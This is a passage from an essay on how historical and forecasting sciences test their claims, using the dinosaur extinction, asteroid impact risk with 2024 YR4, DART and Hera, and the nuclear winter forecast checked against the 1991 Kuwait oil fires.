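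This is a problem for the volcanic explanation. If the warming killed the dinosaurs, they should have died near its peak, but the mass extinction came nearly 200,000 years later, when the warming was over. *The extinction of dinosaurs was not caused by volcanic eruptions* reports that a team from Utrecht and Manchester similarly concluded that the climatic disturbance had largely subsided thousands of years before the asteroid struck.

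Some researchers still defend a volcanic role. Sharma, Adatte and colleagues, in *Paleoenvironmental implications of Deccan volcanism relative to the Cretaceous-Paleogene (K-Pg) mass extinction*, note that peak eruptions began about 250,000 years before the boundary and continued beyond it, which they think suggests a causal link. Westerhold and colleagues themselves see signs of new, sulphur-rich eruptions from about 66.07 million years ago, which may have put ecosystems under stress. The eruptions may therefore have made the extinction worse, but they now look weak as its main cause. Ying, Monteiro and colleagues (2026), in *Darkness and body size shaped end-Cretaceous marine extinction patterns*, write of "overwhelming evidence" that the impact triggered the extinction in the oceans.

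How the impact caused the extinctions is much less settled. Rodiouchkina, Goderis and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced contribution of sulfur to the mass extinction*, argue that sulphur mattered less than others had thought. Riddle (2026), in *Heat-trapping asteroid dust may have incinerated the dinosaurs within hours*, reports a proposal that fine dust trapped the heat of falling debris and killed the dinosaurs almost at once. Ying and colleagues attribute the losses of marine plankton mostly to darkness.

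### The search for a smoking gun

Cleland (2012), in *Differences in the methodology and justification of the field sciences*, describes the method behind this kind of work in two stages. Scientists first propose several competing explanations for a puzzling set of traces. They then search for what she calls a smoking gun, a further trace that one explanation accounts for better than the others do. A smoking gun need not refute the other explanations. It also favors one explanation only over those proposed so far, so a later discovery or a new hypothesis can end its status as a smoking gun.

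Scientists who work this way don't accept every promising trace. In 1996 a team at the Johnson Space Center argued that ALH84001, a meteorite from Mars, held signs of ancient microbes. They later called its magnetite crystals a smoking gun, because no known process except life made crystals of that shape and purity. Most of their colleagues were not convinced, because a lifeless process might still be found and years of intense study had produced no second trace that was equally hard to explain without microbes. In the dinosaur case, shocked quartz had provided a second trace.

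Cleland expects smoking guns to exist because of what the philosopher David Lewis called the asymmetry of overdetermination. Events usually leave far more traces than anyone needs to infer them, but present conditions seldom determine what will happen. If a baseball breaks a window, almost any handful of the scattered glass is enough to show that the window broke. Someone who wanted to hide the breakage would have to deal separately with every fragment and the ball, though catching the ball would have been enough to prevent it. A short circuit can burn a house down, but only if something flammable is nearby and no sprinkler puts the fire out.

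Physicists and philosophers dispute where this asymmetry comes from, and Cleland accepts that traces may make a past event only highly probable, not certain. Lewis's thesis requires that the traces exist, but not that people could ever find or read them. The asymmetry gives geologists a good reason to keep looking, but they may not succeed, because traces fade and some disappear.

### Patterns, models and predictions

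Turner thinks Cleland describes one common way of studying the past well but leaves out several others. Some discoveries have no smoking gun. For example, palaeontologists have noticed that animals that appear just after a mass extinction tend to be smaller than those before it, which they call the Lilliput effect. No single fossil could establish this, because it is a pattern across a huge number of fossils.

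Turner also complains that Cleland ignores models. Palaeontologists have built replicas of the crests of duck-billed dinosaurs to study their acoustics, and have had living birds run through mud to learn how stride length varies with speed. The philosopher Adrian Currie argues in *Rock, Bone, and Ruin* (2018) that such simulations and analogues can provide evidence where traces are scarce, so critics who look only at the traces underestimate how much scientists can learn about the past.

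These substitutes are only partial tests, because their results may not carry over to the real event. Turner's criticism is a little unfair to Cleland, who gave models a modest role in her 2001 paper. She thought they could suggest what to look for in nature but were only as reliable as their assumptions. Early simulations of a "snowball Earth", covered in ice from pole to pole, implied, for example, that the freeze could never end. The modellers had left out volcanoes, which would have kept releasing carbon dioxide until the ice melted.

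Laboratory work can fail in the same way. In 1953 Stanley Miller passed electrical discharges through methane, hydrogen, ammonia and water, and obtained amino acids, some of the building blocks of life. Many people took this as a test of how life began. But most scientists now think that the early atmosphere contained little methane or ammonia, so Miller's result, though sound as chemistry, can't be assumed to apply to the young earth.

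The plankton study by Ying and colleagues shows how researchers can check a model of extinctions that left no fossil record. Many plankton had no shells and left no fossils, so nobody can count directly how many kinds died. The team simulated the first century after the impact, starting with about a hundred types of plankton. In the simulation, the sea surface cooled from about 26°C to 12°C within three years, and 78% of the types died out. The losses included all of the foraminifera, single-celled organisms whose shells fossilise well. Real fossils show that nearly all the floating foraminifera did die out. The model's result for this group is therefore close to the fossil record, which gives some reason to trust its results for the groups that left no fossils.

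They could also change one condition in the model at a time, which nobody can do with the past. When they held sunlight at its level before the impact, most of the plankton diversity survived, except at high latitudes. Holding the temperature steady instead made little difference, so they attribute the loss to darkness.

The model's agreement with the fossils is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be, because the researchers already knew the fossil pattern when they built the model. The model also matches the pattern only if larger plankton die out at a higher total biomass than smaller ones. But this rule has a justification independent of the fossils. The team set each extinction threshold at the mass of a single individual, and a population that weighs less than that is extinct.

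Turner's third complaint concerns Cleland's later claim that successful predictions rarely play a central part in deciding what happened in the past. Nobody predicted the iridium, which the Alvarezes found while trying to work out how long the clay had taken to settle. Nobody could have deduced it from an impact either, since some asteroids contain little iridium and geological processes might have dispersed it. Turner replies that a prediction need not be a deduction. An impact makes an iridium layer more probable than a plague does, so in this looser sense the impact hypothesis predicts one. Ward's work is a stronger example, because the Alvarezes proposed the impact before anyone knew about the French ammonites and so cannot have tailored the hypothesis to fit them.

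Turner seems to be right about this, which matters for Gee's charge because it means that historical hypotheses can risk being refuted. Popper thought so too. Dolbeault (2024), in *Is Darwinism a Metaphysical Research Program?*, reports that Popper wrote to *New Scientist* in 1980 to make clear that he did not deny that the historical sciences, including palaeontology, were scientific. He thought they met his criterion of testability. He did have doubts about natural selection as a general theory, which he considered hard to test because it made too few precise predictions, but he had no objection to claims about the evolutionary past.

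### Why forecasts get less help

The dinosaur case refutes (D) as it stands, because geologists have repeatedly put the impact hypothesis to tests it could have failed. A critic can retreat to a narrower assumption, that a claim about the *future* with no usable decisive test is not testable. Fossils and craters don't refute that assumption, because they are evidence about the past. Someone who defends a forecast of catastrophe by pointing out that the dinosaurs' extinction can't be repeated overlooks this difference between claims about the past and claims about the future.

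The difference follows from Lewis's asymmetry. As Cleland puts it, "The present contains records of the past but no records of the future", so fieldwork cannot find a smoking gun for a disaster that has not happened. Geologists confidently infer that a huge eruption took place 2.1 million years ago in what is now Yellowstone National Park, from a small part of the material it left. Predicting the next eruption of Vesuvius is much harder, even a short time ahead, because many conditions, some unknown, could prevent it.

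A forecast therefore has to get its support elsewhere. One source is regularities tested on other occasions. Astronomers can forecast an eclipse centuries ahead because they know the laws of motion and because little besides the positions and speeds of a few bodies affects the result. The other source is past events of the same kind, which show how often something happens and what tends to follow. Forecasts of asteroid impacts can draw on both. A forecast about the first superintelligence has no past events of the same kind, so it depends on regularities tested in other systems and on the argument that they also hold for the new one.

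Geologists can be confident that the impact killed the dinosaurs while still arguing about whether heat, cold or darkness did it, because the fossils record the outcome. Forecasters have no such record for the next large impact, so they also need to know the mechanism. The Chicxulub asteroid hit rock rich in carbonate and sulphur. If gases from that rock caused most of the extinctions, an equally large asteroid that landed somewhere else might kill far fewer species. If dust and darkness caused most of them, the location would probably matter less.

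## Asteroid impact: forecasting a disaster from its parts

Scientists don't have to wait for an impact to test the claim that an asteroid a kilometre or more across will one day hit the earth and could end civilisation. The claim divides into parts that they can study separately: how many large asteroids there are, where they are going, how much energy one would release, and what that energy would do to the climate and to crops. This is evidence against the narrower assumption that a claim about the future is untestable unless somebody can carry out its decisive test.

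### How many asteroids, and how often they hit

Survey telescopes photograph the same patch of sky several times a night, and software picks out the points of light that have moved against the stars. By late 2025 astronomers had catalogued about 40,000 asteroids whose orbits bring them near the earth's orbit, including nearly 900 that are at least a kilometre across.

To estimate how many asteroids they have missed, astronomers borrow a method that ecologists use to count the fish in a lake. If 95 of the next 100 large asteroids a survey finds are already in the catalogue, the catalogue is about 95% complete. The bridge assumption is that the missing asteroids are as easy to see as the known ones. Some are harder to see because they spend most of their time in the sun's glare, so astronomers simulate the surveys to correct for this. They estimate that they have found about 95% of the kilometre-sized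 asteroids but fewer than half of those over 140 metres.

Astronomers calculate from the number of asteroids and their orbits that a kilometre-sized one hits the earth about once in 500,000 years. The Moon's craters provide a separate check. The Moon has no weather to erase them, and Apollo rocks give the ages of some of its surfaces, so scientists can estimate an impact rate by counting the craters on those surfaces. This rate roughly agrees with the one from telescopes, although it relies on a different assumption, that the average over billions of years still holds today.

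The agreement is worse for small objects. On 15 February 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres across exploded some 30 kilometres above Chelyabinsk, Russia, and the shock wave injured about 1,500 people, mostly by breaking windows. Telescopes missed the asteroid because it approached from the direction of the sun. Researchers then examined two decades of records of such explosions and argued that objects of this size arrive several times more often than the telescope counts implied.

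A prediction that a kilometre-sized asteroid will hit Earth "one day" has no deadline by which it could fail, but an estimate of how often such asteroids hit can be wrong. An average of one strike every 500,000 years means a 1 in 5,000 chance per century and an 86% chance of at least one strike over a million years. Surveys have found 95% of these asteroids, and none of those will hit in the next hundred years. If only the undiscovered 5% could hit, the chance of a strike in that time falls to about 1 in 100,000, excluding comets, which can arrive from the outer solar system with little warning.

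### Where an asteroid is going

Astronomers have predicted real impacts. On 6 October 2008 a telescope in Arizona found 2008 TC3, an asteroid about four metres across, and astronomers calculated that it would hit the atmosphere over northern Sudan in less than a day. It did, and searchers later collected hundreds of meteorites from the desert. In 1993 astronomers calculated that the fragments of comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 would strike Jupiter the following year, and more than twenty did between 16 and 22 July 1994.

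These were decisive tests of the orbital part of the forecast, and they were safe because the asteroid was tiny and the comet hit another planet. The inference from these cases to a large asteroid is unusually strong, because gravity moves large and small bodies alike, and the other forces that complicate the calculation, such as the pressure of sunlight, disturb a large body less.

Predicting a particular impact years ahead is harder, as asteroid 2024 YR4 showed. Astronomers discovered it with a telescope in Chile on 27 December 2024. The asteroid is about 60 metres across, and early observations could not exclude an impact on 22 December 2032. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026) recounts that observatories reported precise new positions almost daily until the end of January. The chance of impact then passed 1%, and the asteroid became the first since Apophis,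 discovered in 2004, to rise above level 2 on the Torino scale, which ranks impact hazards from 0 to 10.

The European Space Agency (ESA) put the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth at 1.2% on 29 January 2025 and 1.8% on 6 February. It expected the chance to rise further before falling if the asteroid followed the usual pattern. The chance reached 2.8% on 18 February, and observations by the Very Large Telescope in Chile halved it the next day, according to an ESA article that YubaNet reposted. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 impact risk rises and falls* (2025) gives a figure of 0.001% by 25 February.

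The asteroid had not changed course. A simplified example with invented figures shows why the estimated chance of impact rose and then collapsed. Suppose the asteroid will be somewhere on a line a million kilometres long on the day in question, with every position equally likely, and the earth, about 12,800 kilometres wide, is on that line. The chance of impact is 12,800 divided by a million, or 1.3%. New observations shorten the line to 450,000 kilometres. If the earth is still on it, the chance rises to 2.8%, because astronomers have ruled out many of the positions where the asteroid would miss. When the line shrinks again and no longer includes the earth, the chance drops to zero.

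This pattern is compatible with well-calibrated forecasts, because the probability does not rise for every asteroid. If forecasters expected it to rise, perhaps they should give a higher figure straight away. Of 1,000 asteroids that each have a 1.2% chance of hitting, about 12 will hit, and all 12 must pass through 2.8% on the way to certainty. If the 2.8% figure is also well calibrated, those 12 should make up 2.8% of the asteroids that reach it, which is about 430 asteroids. The probability for the other 570 or so falls towards zero without reaching 2.8%, and few people outside astronomy hear of them.

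The asteroid still had a chance of hitting the Moon, which had grown to 4.3% by the time it faded from view in 2025. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* describes how astronomers, who had widely assumed that they would not see it again until 2028, found two brief opportunities to observe it with the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026. They used the earlier observations to predict its position in the sky to within about 0.7 arcseconds, or one five-thousandth of a degree, and Webb found it. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) uses the new positions to calculate that the asteroid will pass 22,900 kilometres from the Moon's centre, give or take 800, and rules out any impact on the earth in the next hundred years. Allowing for the Yarkovsky effect, the slight push that an asteroid gets from radiating heat, widened the uncertainty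 by only 5%.

### How much energy a strike releases

An asteroid's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed. A sphere 60 metres across, like 2024 YR4, has a volume of about 113,000 cubic metres. At 2,600 kilograms per cubic metre, a reasonable density for a stony asteroid, its mass is about 294 million kilograms. On this orbit it would hit the Earth at about 17 kilometres per second, with an energy of 4.2 × 10<sup>16</sup> joules. One megaton of TNT is 4.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> joules, so the impact would release about 10 megatons. It would hit the Moon, whose gravity is weaker, at about 14 kilometres per second and release about 7 megatons. *Observation Timelines for the Potential Lunar Impact of Asteroid 2024 YR4* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives 6.5 megatons for the lunar impact.

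On 30 June 1908 an object exploded in the air near the Tunguska river in Siberia and flattened about 2,000 square kilometres of forest. Most estimates of the explosion's energy, based on the fallen trees and on instrument recordings of the blast, lie between 3 and 15 megatons.

The Chelyabinsk asteroid can't test the formula, because researchers worked out its size from the energy that sensors recorded. For an asteroid 19 metres across, with a density of 3,300 kilograms per cubic metre and a speed of 19 kilometres per second, the formula gives about half a megaton, which matches the recorded energy. The small asteroid over Sudan is better evidence, because astronomers estimated its size from its brightness before it hit. The formula gives between one and two kilotons, and sensors recorded about one.

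The asteroid's size is usually the uncertain input, because a small pale asteroid can look as bright as a large dark one. Overestimating the diameter by 20% makes the energy estimate 73% too high, since mass grows with the cube of the diameter.

An asteroid a kilometre across, at the same density and speed as in the first calculation, would release about 47,000 megatons. Nobody has seen a strike of that size on the earth, but astronomers have seen some on Jupiter, when fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit it. The fragments threw plumes thousands of kilometres above the clouds and left dark patches that lasted for months, the largest about as wide as the earth. Some astronomers had expected little visible effect. The strikes showed that a fragment perhaps a kilometre across can spread debris over an enormous area. The measurements from Jupiter do not apply directly to the earth, because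 Jupiter has no solid ground and the fragments hit it at 60 kilometres per second.

### DART and the momentum factor

The forecast also depends on nobody pushing the asteroid aside. To test whether this was possible, NASA crashed the 580-kilogram Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) spacecraft into a harmless asteroid at 6.1 kilometres per second on 26 September 2022. The target, Dimorphos, was about 151 metres across and circled a larger asteroid, Didymos, every 11 hours and 55 minutes.

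NASA chose a moonlet as the target because a push of this size barely changes an asteroid's path around the sun, but telescopes can precisely time a moonlet's short orbit from the dips in brightness when one body passes in front of the other. Before the crash, NASA defined success as a change of at least 73 seconds in the orbital period. *Momentum Transfer from the DART Mission Kinetic Impact on Asteroid Dimorphos* (Cheng, Agrusa and colleagues, 2023) reported that the period had shortened by 33 minutes, give or take one minute. *Gravitational scattering of ejecta in the Didymos system* (2025) cites later measurements of about 33.3 minutes. It also notes that about 30 seconds of the drop seem to have come in the weeks after the crash, which is puzzling because debris falling back then should have lengthened the period slightly.

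Whether the method would work on another asteroid depends partly on the momentum factor, β, which is roughly the momentum the asteroid gains divided by the momentum the spacecraft brings. Recoil from the debris thrown out by the crash adds nothing to the push if β is 1 and doubles it if β is 2.

The spacecraft's momentum was about 3.5 million kilogram-metres per second. Cheng and colleagues calculated from the change in the orbit that Dimorphos's speed along its orbit fell by 2.7 millimetres per second. To convert that into momentum, they needed Dimorphos's mass, which nobody had measured. If its density were 2,400 kilograms per cubic metre, about the same as the whole system's, Dimorphos would have a mass of about 4.3 billion kilograms and would have gained 11.7 million kilogram-metres per second, 3.3 times the spacecraft's momentum. After allowing for the angles of the impact and the debris,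 Cheng and colleagues got a β of 3.61 for that density. β ranged from 2.2 to 4.9 across the densities they thought plausible.

The lower end now looks right. Makadia, Chesley and colleagues (2026), in *Direct detection of an asteroid's heliocentric deflection*, measured how the crash had changed the pair's path around the sun, partly by timing when the asteroids passed in front of stars. The pair's speed had changed by only 11.7 millionths of a metre per second. They estimated the density of Dimorphos at 1,540 kilograms per cubic metre and β for the pair's motion around the sun at 2.0, give or take 0.3. Song, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DART ejecta reveal the recoil momentum budget of a kinetic impact*, instead reconstructed the debris from images and got a β of 2.13 for Dimorphos, give or take 0.19. The best estimate has fallen from about 3.6 to about 2 because the estimated mass of Dimorphos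 is lower, while the measured change in its orbit is almost the same as before.

DART was a severe test of whether a spacecraft could hit a small asteroid and measurably shift it, but a much weaker test of the models of the crash. Before the impact, *Effects of impact and target parameters* (2022) predicted a β between 1 and 5, depending on the asteroid's material, and very few plausible results would have fallen outside that range.

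### What Hera has found so far

ESA's Hera spacecraft has reached the two asteroids and now provides a harder test of the models. Its first close images, which ESA released on 25 November 2026, show a crater almost as wide as Dimorphos, so that one side looks flattened, according to Astronomy Now's *NASA’s spacecraft impact left stadium-sized crater in asteroid, ESA’s Hera reveals* (2026). Dimorphos used to keep the same face towards Didymos but now tumbles, and hundreds of boulders move around the pair. Scientists had debated whether Dimorphos would have a crater, a new shape or neither. Hera's principal investigator, Patrick Michel, quoted in Greenwood's *First Images Reveal Results of NASA’s Asteroid-Smashing Mission*, said the answer was "all three at once", since the boulder fields away from the crater look unchanged.

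GeekRadar's *Hera finds a crater as wide as one face of Dimorphos* (2026) explains why this result is hard for modellers to match. In some 2024 simulations that matched the debris and the new orbit, the crash reshaped the moonlet so thoroughly that it left no distinct crater. A good model must now produce a flattened face and leave the far side intact. The result may also be a problem for Song and colleagues, whose reconstruction implies an initial cavity between 64 and 96 metres across. The walls of such a cavity can slump and widen it, so this width is not directly comparable with what Hera saw, but the gap is large enough to need explaining.

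Hera still has to measure the mass of Dimorphos, which the images do not reveal. A good measurement would give a more precise value of β and test the density that Song and colleagues predict. ESA plans to bring the spacecraft from 25 or 30 kilometres to about 13 kilometres in December, and in January 2027 to release two small satellites, Juventas and Milani, which will study the moonlet's interior and the surrounding dust.

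Even a perfect value of β for Dimorphos would apply only to one small, loose pile of rubble. Song and colleagues estimate that debris faster than a metre per second made up only 4% of the ejected mass but supplied 71% of the extra push, so an asteroid that throws out less fast debris could respond quite differently. An asteroid's size matters more. If a lone asteroid like Dimorphos received the same change of speed along its path around the sun, it would be about 2,600 kilometres off its old course after ten years, which is less than half the earth's radius. The same spacecraft would shift a kilometre-wide asteroid of equal density by only about nine kilometres in the same time. Deflecting one that big would take far more momentum or much more warning.

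### The weakest link

Tunguska and Chelyabinsk show what a blast does to trees and windows. An asteroid that threatened civilisation would do so mainly by darkening the sky with dust, sulphur and perhaps soot, and the evidence about that effect is much poorer. The end of the dinosaurs shows that an asteroid about ten kilometres across can cause a mass extinction, but that asteroid carried about a thousand times the energy of one a kilometre across. In 1994 the planetary scientists Clark Chapman and David Morrison put the size needed to kill a quarter of humanity somewhere between about half a kilometre and five kilometres. Energy varies a thousandfold across that range, and asteroids at the lower end hit Earth more than a hundred times as often as those at the upper end.

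Climate models still have this problem. In 2025 Lan Dai and Axel Timmermann simulated the dust from an asteroid 500 metres across. In their worst case, 400 million tonnes of dust cooled the earth by up to 4°C and cut rainfall by about 15%. But they had to choose the amount of dust, and nobody has measured how much a strike of that size would raise.

The effect on society is harder still to predict. The eruption of Tambora in 1815 cooled the earth by perhaps half a degree, and the next summer harvests failed in New England and much of western Europe. People went hungry, but no civilisation fell. Today's world has about eight times as many people, along with long-distance trade and better ways of storing food, and nobody knows whether it would cope better or worse with several bad harvests in a row. There is also no agreed measure of "the end of civilisation", unlike an asteroid's diameter,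 speed and energy.

This doubt accounts for most of the uncertainty in the final figure. If a kilometre-sized strike has a 50% chance of ending civilisation, then a rate of 1 in 5,000 per century makes the risk of such a collapse 1 in 10,000 per century. If the chance is 1%, the risk is 1 in 500,000, and better telescopes cannot help us determine which figure is right.

A critic could fairly complain that quoting such a figure without explaining it makes a guess about society seem as reliable as astronomy. That is a reason to distrust the figure, but the weakness of the last step doesn't make the earlier steps less reliable. Even if every crop model were wrong, the evidence from the Moon's craters would remain, and large asteroids would still hit the earth at about the same rate.

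Asteroid forecasters also say what evidence would change their minds. While the estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth was still rising, ESA explained that it would quickly drop to zero if new observations showed that Earth was outside the region where the asteroid could be. After the observations came in, astronomers withdrew the warning within about a week of the estimate's peak.

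## Nuclear winter: a forecast tested on smaller fires

Scientists understand the darkness that would follow a large asteroid impact less well than the impact's other effects. Nuclear winter is a forecast of similar darkness caused by smoke from burning cities. Researchers can't burn a hundred cities to test the forecast, so they have studied smaller fires. In 1991 some of the scientists behind the forecast made a public prediction about the effects of one set of fires, which proved wrong.

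### From explosion to famine

A nuclear explosion gives off a pulse of heat that can ignite buildings kilometres away, while the blast breaks gas lines and starts more fires. If enough fuel burns close together in light winds, the fires may merge into a firestorm, which draws in air from every side and sends it up in one hot column carrying soot, the black part of smoke. Some of the soot soon falls back as black rain, as it did at Hiroshima. The rest absorbs sunlight, warms the air around it and rises with that air, a process called self-lofting.

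The harm soot does depends largely on how high it rises. In the troposphere, the lowest 10 to 15 kilometres of the atmosphere, rain removes most smoke within days or weeks. The stratosphere above has almost no rain, so soot can stay there for years. It would spread around the world and block sunlight, cooling the land and causing harvests to fail even in countries outside the war.

*Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) describes how researchers study these steps one by one, using theory, simulation and comparison with similar events. Asteroid forecasters work similarly, but their steps are easier to separate because the climate after an impact doesn't affect the asteroid's orbit. In a nuclear winter, soot changes the winds and rain that would otherwise remove it, so researchers can't work out how long it would last without also working out its effect on the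 weather.

### The 1983 forecast and its revision

Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan made the first detailed forecast in *Nuclear winter* (1983). Their main case was a 5,000-megaton war between the United States and the Soviet Union, with a fifth of the explosive yield used on cities and industry. For many wars of about this size, they calculated that average light levels could fall to a few per cent of normal and land temperatures to between −15 and −25°C.

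The team's climate model was crude, as Levi and Rothman (1985) explain in another article called *Nuclear winter*. It treated the Northern Hemisphere as a single column of air above a planet without oceans, with the smoke spread evenly from the start. The team estimated separately that oceans would make the drop in temperature about 30% smaller in the middle of continents and 70% smaller near coasts.

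To estimate the smoke, they multiplied the area burned by the fuel burned per square metre, the share of that fuel that becomes smoke, and the share of the smoke that black rain leaves in the air:

| Type of land | Area burned (km²) | Fuel burned (kg per m²) | Share that becomes smoke | Share left after black rain | Smoke (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 500,000 | 5 | 3.2% | 100% | 81 |
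| Inner city | 12,000 | 100 | 2.3% | 50% | 14 |
| Outer city | 228,000 | 15 | 4.5% | 75% | 115 |

Levi and Rothman gave each of these inputs the range they thought reasonable and found that the total could be anywhere from 4 to 318 million tonnes. They also examined one of the study's most quoted results, that as little as 100 megatons on city centres could cause a nuclear winter. For that case the team had doubled both the fuel per square metre and the share of each city that counted as its centre, and had more than doubled the share of fuel that became lasting smoke. With the inputs from the main case, the team would have got only about a tenth as much smoke.

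*Climate and Smoke* (1990), by Turco, Toon and colleagues, revised many of the inputs. Its estimates for some fuels, such as construction timber, were a third to a half of the earliest ones. But laboratory fires had suggested that much more of the fuel turns into soot, and the team expected rain to remove at most 10 to 25% of the soot immediately, instead of 25 to 50%. The changes roughly cancelled out. Newer three-dimensional climate models gave an average summer cooling of 10 to 20°C over land in the northern mid-latitudes.

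Their central estimate of the darkness is easy to reproduce. They assumed that a full-scale war would produce 105 million tonnes of soot and that rain would quickly remove a fifth of it. Spread over the Northern Hemisphere, the remaining 84 million tonnes come to about a third of a gram per square metre. Each gram absorbs as much light as a black sheet of 7 square metres, so the optical depth, a measure of how much light a layer blocks, is 0.33 × 7, or 2.3. When the sun is overhead, the share of light that gets through is *e* to the power of minus the optical depth, or 10% here. However, they gave a range of 0.24 to 10.4 for the optical depth, which means that anywhere from 79% of the light to almost none would get through.

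Revisions that cancel out are somewhat suspicious, because a team that expects a certain answer may stop looking for errors once it gets it. But the cooling step had independent support. In 1982 smoke from forest fires in Alberta lowered daytime temperatures in the north-central United States by 1.5 to 4°C. In 1987 smoke lay over the Klamath River valley in California for three weeks, and daytime temperatures there were up to 20°C below normal. These fires partly tested the claim that thick smoke cools the land beneath it, but they could not show how high the smoke from a city would rise or how long it would last.

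### The fires in Kuwait

In January 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraqi forces began setting fire to Kuwaiti oil wells. Zimmer (1992), in *Discover*, recounts that Sagan said on American television on 22 January that the effects would be "very similar" to those of the Tambora eruption, which led to the failed harvests of 1816. Roylance (1991), in *Scientists fear crop damage from oil fire*, reports Sagan's warning that the smoke could disrupt farming across South Asia. The main worry was the monsoon. If smoke cooled the Tibetan plateau by even a couple of degrees, the air above it might stop rising and drawing in moist air from the ocean, and hundreds of millions of people might have nothing to harvest.

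This forecast did not require the smoke to reach the stratosphere. Turco calculated that self-lofting could carry a significant amount to the upper troposphere, just below it. Rain would eventually remove the smoke, but the wells would keep replacing it. In 1982, the chemist Paul Crutzen and John Birks had been the first to draw attention to the smoke of a nuclear war. According to *Against the Current* (1991), Crutzen predicted that a hundred days of burning could produce a cloud covering half the Northern Hemisphere. *A Weapon Beyond Control*, a Los Angeles Times article (1991), gives a figure of 20 to 40% of the hemisphere. It describes the outcome as not certain, but the danger as likely enough to affect both sides' war plans.

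Richard Small, an atmospheric scientist at a Californian research company, expected much less. He used lower estimates of the smoke and predicted that most of it would rise only about three kilometres. That January, he told the Pentagon he did not expect climatic upheavals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kuwait Oil Fires*, though he cautioned that there had been no comparable event. The British Meteorological Office and a group at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory also expected little effect on global temperatures, as *Science* reported in *Nuclear winter from gulf war discounted*.

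Two teams published more detailed simulations while the wells burned. *Environmental effects from burning oil wells in Kuwait* (Browning, Allam and Ballard, 1991) used satellite observations to constrain its model. It predicted that most of the smoke would stay in the lowest few kilometres and that any change in the monsoon would be no larger than its natural variation. *Climate response to smoke from the burning oil wells in Kuwait* (Bakan, 1991) simulated a cooling of 4°C in the Gulf region and no weakening of the monsoon. The fires were an unusually good test because scientists had publicly disagreed about the result before anybody knew it.

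Iraqi forces set fire to about 610 wells and other oil facilities. *A Weapon Beyond Control* considers 363 wells, so enough burned to test its forecast. In *Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires* (1992), Hobbs and Radke report measurements from two aircraft that flew through the smoke in May and June 1991. They found no smoke above about six kilometres, and the stratosphere in that region begins at about 13. The local effects were severe. The thickest smoke absorbed 75 to 80% of the sun's radiation, and Bahrain, about 400 kilometres away, had its coldest May in 35 years. But the monsoon did not fail, and the effects on the global climate were insignificant.

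Hobbs and Radke attribute this partly to the amount of soot, which at about 3,400 tonnes a day was a twentieth of some worst-case predictions. The smoke was also paler than they had expected for burning oil, since about 30% of its mass was salt, probably from brine that came up with the oil. The fires were too weak to push the smoke through the layers of stable air over the region. The particles also took up water easily, so clouds and rain would have removed them within days.

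### Was the explanation ad hoc?

Turco told Zimmer that comparisons with nuclear winter were "irrelevant", because the fires produced less than 1% as much smoke as a full-scale nuclear war would. That difference explains why the fires did not freeze the Northern Hemisphere, but not why Turco's forecast for Kuwait was wrong, since he had already accounted for the smaller amount of smoke. At least one step in his calculation was wrong, and he had used the same methods to forecast nuclear winter.

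Someone who still believed in nuclear winter could say that burning cities would behave differently from burning oil wells. That reply is ad hoc unless it has new, testable consequences.

The claim that the fires were too weak does well by this standard. Small and Browning's team had predicted that the smoke would stay low before the aircraft measured it, so nobody invented the claim to explain away the result. It also implies that hotter fires under less stable air should send smoke much higher, which could have been false. But it protects the nuclear winter forecast only if burning cities would be hot enough to lift smoke that high, and the fires in Kuwait provided no evidence about that.

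The explanation that the soot mixed with water also had some basis before the fires. In 1990 Turco and colleagues assumed that fresh soot mostly repels water, because in laboratory tests only about 1% of soot particles from kerosene had started cloud droplets. They noted some evidence that soot from crude oil might do so more readily, but seem to have given it little weight in their forecast for Kuwait. This explanation can also be tested, because it implies that rain should remove soot from different fuels at different rates.

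The paleness of the smoke is a much poorer excuse, because it can't explain why the Kuwaiti smoke stayed low if smoke from cities would not. Scientists measure paleness by the share of the blocked light that the smoke scatters instead of absorbing. This share was 0.5 to 0.6 for the combined Kuwaiti plume, and the nuclear winter calculations of 1990 assumed 0.6 to 0.65 for smoke from cities. The Kuwaiti smoke was therefore slightly darker than the smoke that was supposed to lift itself into the stratosphere after a war. Near noon, sunlight heated it at about 25°C per day, and Herring's *Radiative properties, dynamics, and chemical evolution of the smoke* reports calculated momentary rates of up to 90°C per day. Hobbs and Radke saw some self-lofting, but it did not take the smoke very high.

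The measurements also made it possible to correct the nuclear winter forecast directly. Turco and colleagues had assumed that about 6% of burning petroleum turns into soot. Hobbs and Radke measured 1.6% and 2.8% at two burning pools of oil, which they thought resembled the oil fires of a nuclear war more closely than burning wells did. With the average of the two, 2.2%, in place of 6%, the total soot from a full-scale war falls from 105 to 82 million tonnes and the optical depth from 2.3 to 1.8. About 17% of the light from an overhead sun would then get through, instead of 10%.

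That would still be very dark. How high the smoke would rise mattered more, and on that question the result from Kuwait should have made people somewhat less confident of nuclear winter. It should not have changed their minds completely, because hundreds of burning wells spread over a desert are not much like a firestorm. But Sagan and his colleagues would surely have counted a failed monsoon in their favour, so they could not treat the monsoon's arrival as no evidence at all.

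### Wildfire smoke in the stratosphere

In August 2017, forest fires in western Canada generated huge thunderclouds that carried about 300,000 tonnes of smoke to the bottom of the stratosphere. *Black carbon lofts wildfire smoke high into the stratosphere* (Yu, Toon and colleagues, 2019) compared satellite observations of the smoke with simulations. The smoke rose from 12 to 23 kilometres within two months, and satellites could detect it for more than eight months. This was good evidence that smoke lofts itself and that it lasts much longer once it is above the rain. If the smoke had stayed at 12 kilometres, that would have been strong evidence against the nuclear winter models.

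However, the agreement between the models and the observations is less impressive than it sounds. Black carbon absorbs sunlight, so smoke that contains more of it rises faster. The team inferred from the rate of rise that black carbon made up 2% of the smoke, so they could not also count that rate as a successful prediction. The smoke's lifetime was also 40% shorter than a standard model predicted. The team concluded that reactions with ozone had destroyed some of the organic carbon, which made up most of the smoke, and they chose a reaction rate that fitted the data.

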